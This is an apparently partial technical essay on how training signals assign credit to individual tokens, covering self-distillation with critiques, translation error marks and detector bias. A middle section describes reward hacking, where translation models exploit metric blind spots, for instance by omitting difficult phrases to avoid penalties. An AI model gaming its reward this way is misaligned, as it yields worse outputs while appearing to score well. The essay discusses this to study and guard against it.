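By the first measure, the matched critique beat GRPO by 16.11 percentage points and the reference solution by 5.27. But the test set has only 30 problems. The 5.27-point gap is the difference between 129 and 110 correct answers out of 360, and the last column differs by a single problem. Kara and Ersoy also used these problems to choose the best checkpoint for each measure. At the end of training, the gap between GRPO and the two self-distillation methods was only about 8 points. The ranking is plausible, but the exact margins are uncertain.

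The plots of individual tokens explain the ranking better than the totals do. In one wrong solution, the matched critique's signal was positive on the correct steps and fell sharply where the reasoning failed. The reference solution's signal was negative almost throughout. It was also negative almost throughout a completely correct solution, because that solution reached the same answer as the reference by a different route and in different words. When an attempt was so poor that the critic had to write a new solution, the matched critique's signal looked much like the reference solution's.

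Kara and Ersoy found that the pattern depends on what the critique repeats. If the critic wrote only that a step was correct, without copying it, the correct tokens still lost probability. If the critic quoted the wrong step and then corrected it, the signal was overwhelmingly positive, including on the mistake. They suggest that this happens because of language models' well-known tendency to continue a repeated passage the way it continued before. The best critique therefore copies the student's text up to the error and leaves the error out.

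This makes it hard to use one critique for both methods. The critique "'Spanish' should be 'Italian'" is ideal for finding a span, because a program can search for the quoted word. But quoting the word in a self-teacher's prompt could make "Spanish" more likely.

The critic's mistakes also end up in the signal. In one problem, the student had to find how many solutions the equation 2x + 3y = 763 has. The student answered that there are infinitely many, which is true for integers, but the reference solution includes only the 127 solutions without negative numbers. The critic therefore marked a step as wrong for ignoring a condition that the problem doesn't state.

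### Where the probability falls

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) supports the main result of Kara and Ersoy. When the self-teacher's prompt contained a reference solution, its probabilities around an error were much like those around correct text. With a critique in the prompt, the two differed. The model's own critiques also produced most of the gain over GRPO that better-informed critiques did.

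However, the fall came after the sentence with the error, where the self-teacher became less likely to continue as the student had. Some of that probability moved to phrases that begin a correction. This makes sense because the self-teacher has to continue from the student's text, including its mistakes. After "I", a model whose prompt includes the complaint about the speaker might predict "mean, we", which would lower the probability of "don't" too.

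A span would mark the error itself, but this signal can fall on the tokens after it, which Training with Annotations leaves out as off-trajectory. In mathematics, a model can usefully learn to stop and correct itself after a slip. A translation shouldn't contain corrections of its own mistakes, so there the signal helps only if it also reaches the wrong word.

The signal can also fade before the mistake is over. *GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the correct answer in the self-teacher's prompt. The self-teacher's probabilities often differ sharply from the student's at the start of a departure and then become similar again, because once the student has written a wrong plan, the next words follow naturally from it. In 100 mathematics solutions, the tokens with large differences were mostly words such as "So", "But" and "Therefore".

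Li and colleagues take these words as signs that the reasoning is changing direction. They start a segment at each large difference, end it when the model becomes much less certain about the next token, and give every token in the segment the first token's weight. This could capture the rest of a wrong plan, but "Therefore" might also stand out only because the reference solution began its sentence with "So". In that case, many correct tokens would get a weight that reflects only a difference in wording.

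### Effects that any feedback would have

Shen and colleagues looked at another reason probabilities change. In one answer to a programming problem, the signal rewarded `import` and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" about as strongly as it rewarded the choice of algorithm. Such words fit almost any programming answer, so they carry little information about this one.

To separate the two, Shen and colleagues keep the answer and the feedback but replace the problem with an unrelated one. If a token remains just as likely, its reward has little to do with the original problem. Their method, CREDIT, subtracts part of the token's log-probability under the unrelated problem from its reward. In the programming example, this removed most of the reward for filler, favoured relevant words such as "swap", and penalized "median", which belonged to a wrong algorithm.

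The gains over SDPO were modest. Average accuracy on science questions and tool use rose from 66.0% to 67.0% with Qwen3-8B, and from 63.8% to 68.2% with OLMo-3-7B. More than half of the OLMo gain came from biology, where each result has a margin of error of over 11 points. Shen and colleagues subtract only a tenth of the generic part, and larger corrections made the results worse. This may be because, as they acknowledge, feedback attached to an unrelated problem makes a strange prompt.

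They also work out what the signal measures if the model's probabilities with and without the feedback are consistent with each other. Bayes' rule then gives

$$A_t = \log \frac{P(f \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(f \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The signal measures how much a token makes the feedback easier to predict. This is a sensible reward if the feedback is a correct answer or a passed test, but it has the wrong sign for a critique. Writing "Spanish" makes a complaint about the wrong language more likely, so "Spanish" would get a positive number. In practice the probability of "Spanish" can still fall, because the prompt presents the critique as advice on an earlier attempt and asks for a new answer. The method relies on the model keeping the earlier attempt and the new answer separate, and the quoted mistakes in Kara and Ersoy's experiment show that the model doesn't always do this.

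### When the prompt gives away the answer

A self-teacher with the solution in its prompt can be confident about steps that the student has no basis for predicting. Wei, Jian and colleagues (2026) argue in *AMR-SD* that the student then learns to imitate the confidence without the reasons for it, and that training can deteriorate later. In their tests with Qwen3-8B, SDPO and GRPO both averaged about 62% on four sciences after 15 training steps, but after 75 steps SDPO was at 70.2% and GRPO at 72.8%. Other researchers have found SDPO ahead on similar tasks, so the result may depend on the training settings.

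Their remedy is to replace the full solution in the self-teacher's prompt with a short text that the model writes first. This text is either a hint about a successful answer or a critique of a failed one, written after comparing it with a correct answer. The final result still decides whether an answer's tokens get a positive or negative advantage. The self-teacher can only increase the size of that advantage, at tokens where its probability differs clearly from the student's, and its influence falls to zero over the first 50 steps.

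The average after 75 steps was 73.6% with Qwen3-8B, barely above GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B it was 76.0%, compared with 69.4% for GRPO and 66.2% for SDPO. A short critique can still leak the answer, as "the answer should be 127" does, but it reveals less than a full solution.

### Three checks

*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) reports the most discouraging results so far. The paper points out that the signal measures how a token's probability changes with the prompt, whereas credit is how the expected result changes with the token, so whether the two agree has to be tested.

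They used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of GPT-OSS, on competition mathematics. For each solution, a stronger model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. Each token's score was its log-probability given the helpful explanation minus its log-probability given the wrong one.

The first check was whether correct solutions had higher average scores than incorrect ones. When one of each was picked at random, the correct one scored higher 50.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. The stronger model could pick the better solution about 94% of the time from the same information, so the token probabilities didn't reflect information that was available.

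An average over a whole solution can easily miss a signal that should be zero almost everywhere. A single token at −3 in a solution of 2,000 tokens moves the average by only 0.0015, which small random shifts elsewhere can easily hide. The two explanations also differed in more than correctness, since the helpful one had some of its numbers hidden and often included formatting advice, while the wrong one included its numbers outright.

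For the second check, Nguyen and colleagues scored each solution with feedback on a different solution to the same problem, to test whether the score partly measured how well a solution matched a description of itself. The figure was 58.8% with a solution's own feedback, and 51.2% or 41.6% with feedback on another, depending on how the feedback was written. The drop is not necessarily a problem for critiques, because a good critique should stop working when it is moved to another answer. For example, a complaint about the wrong language is useless for scoring a translation that names the right one.

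The third check used the token scores in training, and its results are harder to dismiss. GRPO alone reached 64.2% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. When the token scores were added to its advantages in five different ways, accuracy was between 24.2% and 33.9%. In a separate analysis, the 10% of tokens where the model was least certain received 57% to 71% of the total weight. But all five versions used the contrast between helpful and wrong explanations, so they don't directly test SDPO or a matched critique.

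Nguyen and colleagues also report a success. They trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on biology questions, with the correct answer in the self-teacher's prompt. Accuracy rose by 27 to 28 points, and correct solutions outscored incorrect ones 81% to 92% of the time. Correct solutions score higher partly because a model with the correct answer in its prompt gives that answer a higher probability. The difference in scores can come from the last few tokens, so it doesn't show that the signal finds faults in the reasoning.

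In an experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, giving the model a worked solution to a different problem kept much of the benefit of self-distillation, even when the solution was deliberately corrupted. Some of the gain may therefore come from the style of the added text, so improved accuracy alone does not show that the method identifies the tokens at fault.

The MQM data would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give a model critiques of translations that professionals have annotated, and measure how often the large drops in probability occur inside the marked error spans.

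### Spans or a self-teacher

The two approaches fail on different kinds of criticism:

| | Marked spans | Self-teacher |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | annotators or an error detector | a critique, and a model that can use it |
| What a person can inspect | whether the marked words are wrong | a number for each token, without a reason |
| Missing words | nothing to mark | can favour the missing word |
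| Complaints about the whole text | everything or nothing | small changes in many places |
| Severity | minor or major | not recorded |

Re-scoring an answer adds little time to training, but producing the critique can take a lot of compute. In Kara and Ersoy's experiment, a model with nearly twenty times as many parameters as the student had to write a corrected solution for every attempt. A reference solution takes less compute because it can be reused for many attempts.

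The self-teacher's greatest advantage is with omissions. Suppose the critique is that "We don't speak Italian." leaves out *bene*, or "well". With invented probabilities again, the full stop might fall from 0.70 to 0.10 while "well" rises from 0.02 to 0.80, which gives "well" a signal of +3.69. The critique can also make "good" more likely before "Italian", so there is no need to choose between two defensible places for the missing idea.

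SDPO multiplies each word's update by the word's current probability, though, so a word as unlikely as "well" gains probability slowly at first. SDPO also computes separate signals for only about 100 candidate words at each position. If the missing word isn't among them, the model can't learn to write it from this position.

A complaint about tone, such as that a summary reads like a police report, can slightly change the probabilities of many words. These small changes suit a fault with no particular location better than marking a span does. But the self-teacher scores each word after the summary's flat opening, and language models tend to continue in the style they started in, so the effect probably weakens as the text goes on. The effect would also be hard to distinguish from the broad changes in wording that a reference solution causes.

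This method is poor at judging severity. It measures how much the critique lowers a token's probability, which isn't the same as how much harm the error does. A firm remark about the exclamation mark could lower its probability as much as a remark about the language lowers the probability of "Spanish", although MQM gives the two errors very different weights.

A person can judge a marked span by reading the sentence, but a signal of −2.71 on "Spanish" doesn't explain the fall. One way to look for the cause is to remove part of the critique and score the answer again. If the complaint about who is speaking caused the fall on "I", removing that complaint should eliminate the fall on "I" and leave the one on "Spanish".

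## What happens when the wrong tokens are blamed

Annotators, error detectors and self-teachers can all blame a token that did no harm. Training then makes that token less likely, even though a different choice there wouldn't have improved the text. Training can also fail to penalize a harmful token because it wasn't blamed.

In "I don't speak Spanish!", the correct marks are "I" and "Spanish". Three kinds of mistake are easy to show on this sentence:

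| Mistake | Words marked | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | "I", "don't", "Spanish" | penalizes "don't" |
| Missed error | "Spanish" | leaves "I" unpenalized |
| Boundary too wide | "I", "speak Spanish" | penalizes "speak" |

The harm from missing an error depends on how the training method treats unmarked text. Suppose a model wrongly writes "I don't speak Spanish" and only "Spanish" is marked as an error. Text2Grad gives unmarked tokens a reward of zero, so the model only loses a chance to learn from the unmarked "I". Training with Annotations (TWA) trains the model to imitate the text before the first marked error, so the model learns to write "I don't speak".

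Blame can also go wrong when every mark is correct, because a marked word may be the consequence of an earlier mistake.

### One wrong choice, three wrong words

The French sentence "Elle est médecin et elle aime son travail" means "She is a doctor and she loves her work." Suppose a model translates it as "He is a doctor and he loves his work." An annotator can reasonably mark "He", "he" and "his" as errors, since all three contradict the source.

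But the model made only one wrong choice, the first "He". After "He is a doctor and", the natural continuation is "he", and after "he loves" it is "his". The French *son* doesn't indicate the person's gender, because it agrees with *travail* and can mean either "his" or "her".

Penalizing the second pronoun makes "she" more likely after "He is a doctor and". The model may then write "He is a doctor and she loves her work", which seems to be about two people. An annotator might mark only "He" here, so this more confusing sentence could get a better score than the original.

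The size of the problem depends on the training method. Suppose the model gave "He" a probability of 0.30, "he" 0.98 and "his" 0.97. In reinforcement learning with the same negative reward on each token, the downward push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability. That gives 0.70, 0.02 and 0.03, so most of the push falls on "He", the real mistake. TWA also penalizes errors after the first, but its push on a one-word span is proportional to the word's probability. That gives 0.30, 0.98 and 0.97, so "he" and "his" would each be pushed down over three times as much as the mistake that led to them.

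One way to tell whether a wrong word is a cause or a consequence is to replace it and let the model continue. If "She" replaces "He", the model will probably write the other two pronouns correctly, whereas replacing only the second pronoun with "she" leaves the first one wrong.

*How Much, Then Where* (2026) applies a related test to a method that divides the credit for an agent's action among the action's tokens. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In actions with positive credit, replacing tokens that received a large share of it lowered the agent's return by 13.7 percentage points more than replacing tokens that received a small share. In actions with negative credit, replacing the tokens that received the most blame raised the return by 7.9 points more than replacing those that received little. Grouping tokens by how improbable they were under the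 model produced gaps of only 4.8 and 2.3 points, so the credit contained information that the model's uncertainty didn't.

Annotators could also record the dependence directly. If they linked the three pronouns, as RATE allows, training could penalize only the first.

### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

A single score for the whole translation blames "he" and "his" as well as "doctor" and "work". The undeserved blame cancels out over many samples, but it doesn't cancel when it comes from marks that are consistently wrong.

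In the toy example from the beginning, the model chooses between "don't" and "do not", which are equally good, and between "Spanish" and "Italian", with even odds for each choice. An output with "Spanish" has an advantage of −20. Suppose a detector always marks "Spanish", and training applies the advantage only to marked words. Outputs with "Italian" have no marked words, so they have no effect. The average push on "Spanish" is then −5, half of what it was when all words were blamed equally.

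Now suppose the detector also makes a false mark in one out of ten outputs that contain "Spanish". If it is as likely to mark "do not" as "don't", the mistakes cancel, because penalizing "do not" raises "don't" by the same amount. If it only ever marks "don't", nothing raises the word again. The table gives the typical leftover push on "don't", which should be zero, as a share of the average push on "Spanish":

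| Samples | Equal blame | Marks with random false alarms | Marks with false alarms only on "don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 22% | 24% |
| 100 | 10% | 4% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.4% | 10% |

With few samples, even the biased marks are much better than blaming every token equally. Equal blame matches them at 81 samples and is better after that, because only equal blame keeps improving. If the detector made its false mark half as often, equal blame would need 361 samples to match the marks.

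The condition for cancelling is the same one that lets a baseline drop out of the average. Suppose every word $v$ that the model might write at some point would get the same average blame $c$. The average update from that blame is then

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\, c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) = c\, \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. A detector's mistakes are random, in the sense that matters here, if they don't depend on which word the model chose. They are systematic if some choices attract more false marks than equally good alternatives.

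A systematic mistake does the most damage on common words. "Don't" may appear in thousands of outputs during training, while a rare technical term may appear in only ten, too few for a small bias to stand out from the noise.

For these errors to cancel, the model must also train on its own samples. With a fixed collection of texts, a false mark on "don't" lowers its probability, and there is no matching mark on "do not" to restore it. The probability can recover only if the model learns to imitate "don't" from other texts where it is unmarked.

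### Is a mark better than no mark?

Blaming every token gives a precision equal to the share of tokens that are wrong. If 12% of a translation's tokens are wrong, that precision is 12%. A detector has to exceed this figure for its marks to help locate the errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that may often have marked the wrong tokens. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, a source text and several translations with errors marked, and asked it to mark the errors in a new translation by the model they were training. Compared with professional MQM marks, Gemini's precision was 14.3%, its recall 28.8% and its F1 19.1%. A detector they had fine-tuned on MQM data did worse.

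In the training translations, annotators had marked 11.0% of the tokens in English–German and 13.6% in Chinese–English. If the translations Gemini marked had similar error rates, its precision was only slightly better than it would have been if it had marked every token. Its recall was also only slightly better than chance. Gemini marked about twice as much text as the professionals, so if 12% of the text was wrong, it marked about 24%. Marking 24% at random would have found about 24% of the errors, compared with Gemini's 28.8%.

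In a 100-token translation with 12 wrong tokens, marks of this quality would penalize about 3 wrong tokens and 21 correct ones. They would miss the other 9 wrong tokens, and a method that imitates unmarked text could teach the model to repeat them.

This comparison is rough, though, because the detector's scores count characters in the starting model's translations, while the error shares count tokens in translations by WMT systems. The starting model did worse than those systems on MetricX, where lower is better (2.13 against 1.30 for English–German, and 4.53 against 3.41 for Chinese–English). More of its text was probably wrong, which would make Gemini's result look even worse. But the scoring gives only half credit for a wrong character marked with the wrong severity. If every wrong character that Gemini marked had the wrong severity, 28.7% of the marked characters were wrong.

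Newer detectors do better. ORBIT-SC with GPT-5.4 had a precision of 46% in 2026, though any overlap counted as a match.

Precision also depends on how good the translations are. Suppose a detector marks half of all wrong tokens and 5% of correct ones:

| Share of tokens that are wrong | Precision | Precision divided by that share |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 58% | 4.8 |
| 2% | 17% | 8.5 |

The detector still recognizes errors as well as it did before, and its advantage over blaming every word equally has grown. But five out of six words it marks are now correct, so any pattern in its false alarms has more influence on training. Precision measured before training can therefore greatly overstate the precision of the marks the model gets later.

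*In the Blind* (2026) tested xCOMET on 542 documents from the translations that people had rated best, each with at least one error marked by a human annotator. xCOMET found 45.8% of the 1,874 human marks, but only 19.8% of its own 4,433 marks landed on one of them. Some of the others may be real errors that the annotators overlooked.

### Habits that training can learn

xCOMET's extra marks don't look random. In the same documents, it made 41.7 marks for every human mark in English–Chinese, 39.2 in English–Japanese and 31.2 in English–Ukrainian, but only 4.2 in English–Icelandic and 3.7 in English–Estonian. These must be averages of the ratios for individual documents, since the totals come to only 2.4 marks per human mark. They probably exaggerate the overall excess, but the differences between languages are still large.

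The number of errors xCOMET marks is also a poor guide to quality. Its correlation with the number of human marks ranged from −0.08 for English–Chinese to 0.43 for English–Russian. For minor errors alone, the correlation was negative in all seven language pairs. This may be partly because xCOMET labels more errors as major when a translation is bad, which leaves fewer minor ones.

If the reward drops by a fixed amount for every marked word, the model can raise it by writing shorter Chinese translations or by using phrases that xCOMET rarely marks, without making the translations more accurate. Researchers call this reward hacking.

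In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that language models trained on the translation metrics xCOMET and MetricX exploited failures in those metrics when translating into certain languages. They added two checks to the quality score. One matches words in the source with words in the translation, to discourage missing or extra content, and the other checks that the output is in the right language. They used GRPO to train a model for 101 languages, and it beat LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, by a large margin across 1,414 language directions.

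Liu and colleagues scored whole translations, so their results don't directly concern which tokens are blamed. But a token-level tagger has at least one of the same weaknesses. It can't mark a missing word, so a model can avoid a penalty by leaving out a difficult phrase.

Training on a detector can also make the detector less useful for judging the trained model. Suppose it always catches a wrong language name but never a wrong pronoun, and each error occurs in 10% of outputs. It finds half the errors. If training reduces the first error to 1% and leaves the second at 10%, the same detector finds only one error in eleven, because training has removed most of the errors it could catch.

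This may have happened at WMT 2025. Lavie and colleagues report that trained measures, which had done well in recent years, fell behind at scoring individual segments. The top three groups were led by YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which compare a translation with a human reference and don't learn from human ratings. Developers often use trained measures to tune their systems or choose among outputs, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones those measures don't detect.

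However, the test texts in 2025 were also longer and harder than before, and many of the language pairs were new. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. A clearer test would compare how well a measure agrees with people on systems that used it for tuning and on systems that didn't.

### Shuffled and random credit

A model that improves after training on marks hasn't necessarily learned from where the marks were placed. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), language models could improve even when their rewards were random. The researchers tested one proposed explanation, that some models write more good answers for random rewards to reinforce by accident. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint still improved more than the other, although both had seen the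 same number of accidentally rewarded good answers.

The gain also depended on the prompts. Training on random tokens without any cues about the task brought little improvement. So part of a gain can come from abilities the model already had, which almost any training on the task brings out. A study of error marks therefore needs a control that trains the same starting model with random marks.

The early experiment with marked TED talks had such a control, and random marks did worse than human ones. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter version in mathematics. Its method, SCAPO, changes a problem without changing the answer and checks which tokens of a solution become more or less likely. It gives less credit to tokens that are unusually sensitive to the change, since they may depend on irrelevant details. The researchers compared three ways of placing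 these corrections, using Qwen3-1.7B:

| Placement of the corrections | Rank on five competition benchmarks |
|---|---|
| On tokens sensitive to an irrelevant change | 1 |
| Shuffled at random within each solution | 2 |
| On tokens sensitive to a change that alters the answer | 3 |

The shuffled version changes only the location of the numbers, so its lower results suggest that location matters. The last version takes credit away from tokens that respond correctly to the problem, since many tokens ought to change when the answer does. It did worse than random placement, as one would expect if random mistakes partly cancel and systematic ones don't. But these results come from one small model, and mathematics differs from translation in many ways.

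The most relevant translation study is Zi Chen Koo's *From Error Detection to Credit Assignment*, which Machine Translate lists among the WMT 2026 research papers. Koo asks whether xCOMET's error spans provide useful credit for training a model to translate between Chinese and Malay.

Answering that question requires controls beyond a comparison of training with and without marks. One control, like the one Hübotter and colleagues used for SDPO, gives every token in a translation the average of its token rewards. Another moves each mark to a random place in the same translation, keeping its length and severity. A third uses human marks for some of the outputs. If human marks do better than shuffled ones but xCOMET's do not, the problem is the detector. If human marks also do no better than the average, the method may be using good marks badly.

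### Requiring agreement

One remedy is to penalize only the tokens that two annotators or detectors both mark. Suppose 10% of tokens are wrong, and each of two detectors marks half of the wrong tokens and 5% of the correct ones. Of the tokens that one detector marks, 53% are wrong. If the detectors err independently, 92% of the tokens that both mark are wrong, but these include only a quarter of all the wrong tokens.

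The benefit disappears if the detectors make many of the same mistakes. If they share half of their false alarms, precision stays at about 53% while recall still falls to 25%, so the training signal is weaker but no more accurate.

GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all marked too much text around errors in the English–Russian tests, so a majority vote among them might keep the same extra words. Human reviewers seem better at removing mistakes, since they deleted most of the false marks that Riley and colleagues planted. Having them check every output would be too expensive, but they could check a sample for words that the detectors often mark wrongly.

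Requiring agreement also discards real errors that two people locate differently, such as the word order in "We don't Italian speak".

### Weighting by confidence or severity

Training can weight each mark by how likely it is to be right, instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. If experts confirm 80% of a detector's marks on names but only 20% on punctuation, a mark on a name could count four times as much as a mark on punctuation. Setting these weights requires human marks on recent outputs, because the detector's own confidence may be wrong in the same places as its marks.

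The weight won't remove a habit completely. In the toy example, cutting the penalty for false marks on "don't" to a fifth would also cut the bias to a fifth, from 10% of the push on "Spanish" to 2%. Equal blame would still be better eventually, but only after about 2,500 samples instead of 81.

Another option is to penalize only major errors. People agree with each other more on these than on minor errors, and detectors agree with people more on them too. Ignoring xCOMET's minor marks might lose little, because they correlate negatively with human marks. However, the model would learn almost nothing about awkward phrasing, which is common but usually minor. Severity also doesn't separate causes from consequences. "His" is as serious a mistranslation as "He", but in that sentence it is a consequence of "He", so the model shouldn't be penalized for it.

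The evidence for this remedy is indirect because it comes from agreement on marks rather than from training runs that left out the minor errors. Such a run would be easy to add to most of the experiments on severity weights.

### Keeping the whole-text score

When error marks are unreliable, it is safest to use a score for the whole text. Detectors are often better at detecting that a text contains an error than at locating it. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, xCOMET-XXL had an F1 of 0.88 for detecting whether a segment contained an error, but only 0.26 for marking the right characters. The 0.88 is less impressive than it looks, because xCOMET-XXL marked about seven spans per segment. A detector that flagged every segment would also score 0.88 if 79% of them contained errors.

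The strongest evidence for this remedy comes from mathematics, where Nguyen and colleagues got far better results from the final answer alone than from any of their five ways of adding token scores. Outcome checks are much less reliable in translation, so the result may not hold there.

In translation, Zhang and colleagues tested a version of TWA that penalized a translation as a whole if it contained any error. The table gives MetricX scores for models trained on system translations and human references together:

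| Treatment of translations with errors | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate them | 3.16 | 4.09 |
| Penalize the whole translation | 3.16 | 3.99 |
| Leave them out | 2.95 | 4.00 |
| Use the marked spans (TWA) | 2.88 | 3.97 |

Human error marks worked clearly better than blaming the whole translation for English–German, but made little difference for Chinese–English. The comparison somewhat favours the marks, because the unlikelihood loss barely affects long spans, and blaming the whole translation treats it as one long span. Reinforcement learning with a score for the whole text doesn't have this problem.

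A compromise is to give every token the whole-text advantage and let the marks increase it. If $m_t$ is 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other, and $\alpha$ sets the influence of the marks, then

$$A_t = (1 + \alpha m_t)\,\big(R(x, y) - b\big)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, marked tokens get twice the usual advantage. In the toy example with false marks only on "don't", the lasting bias falls from 10% of the push on "Spanish" to about 3%. After 100 samples, the typical leftover push is 8%, compared with 10% for equal blame and 11% for the marks alone. After 10,000 samples, equal blame again leaves the smallest push of the three.

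When good outputs also count, the reward for writing "don't" in a good translation makes up for most of the undeserved penalties. If only marked tokens have weight, a good translation can't make up for any of them, because it has no marked tokens.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) also keeps the reward and adjusts how much of it each token gets. In one example, a model writes a database query in the right format but selects the wrong column. When all tokens share one advantage, the credit for the format outweighs the penalty for the error, so training reinforces the whole query, including the wrong column. The method computes the model's predictions for the query with and without the information behind each reward, such as the database's error message, and gives a token more of that reward the more the two predictions differ. The penalties then fall mainly on the column names,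 and the credit for the format falls on the formatting tags.

Keeping the sign of the reward doesn't guarantee that training goes in the right direction, as Nguyen and colleagues show with an example. Two tokens deserve equal updates, and each starts with a weight of 1. Changing the weights to nearly 2 and nearly 0 keeps them positive with an average of 1, but it almost doubles one update and almost eliminates the other. They expect a noisy token score to be useful as a small addition to the outcome reward even when it would do harm alone, whereas a systematically wrong score can do harm in both cases.

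The influence of the error marks can also be reduced during training, as AMR-SD does with the influence of its self-teacher. This would suit error marks because they help most early on, when there are few samples and the noise is large. Later, the noise has had time to average out, the model makes fewer errors, and a larger share of the marks are false alarms.
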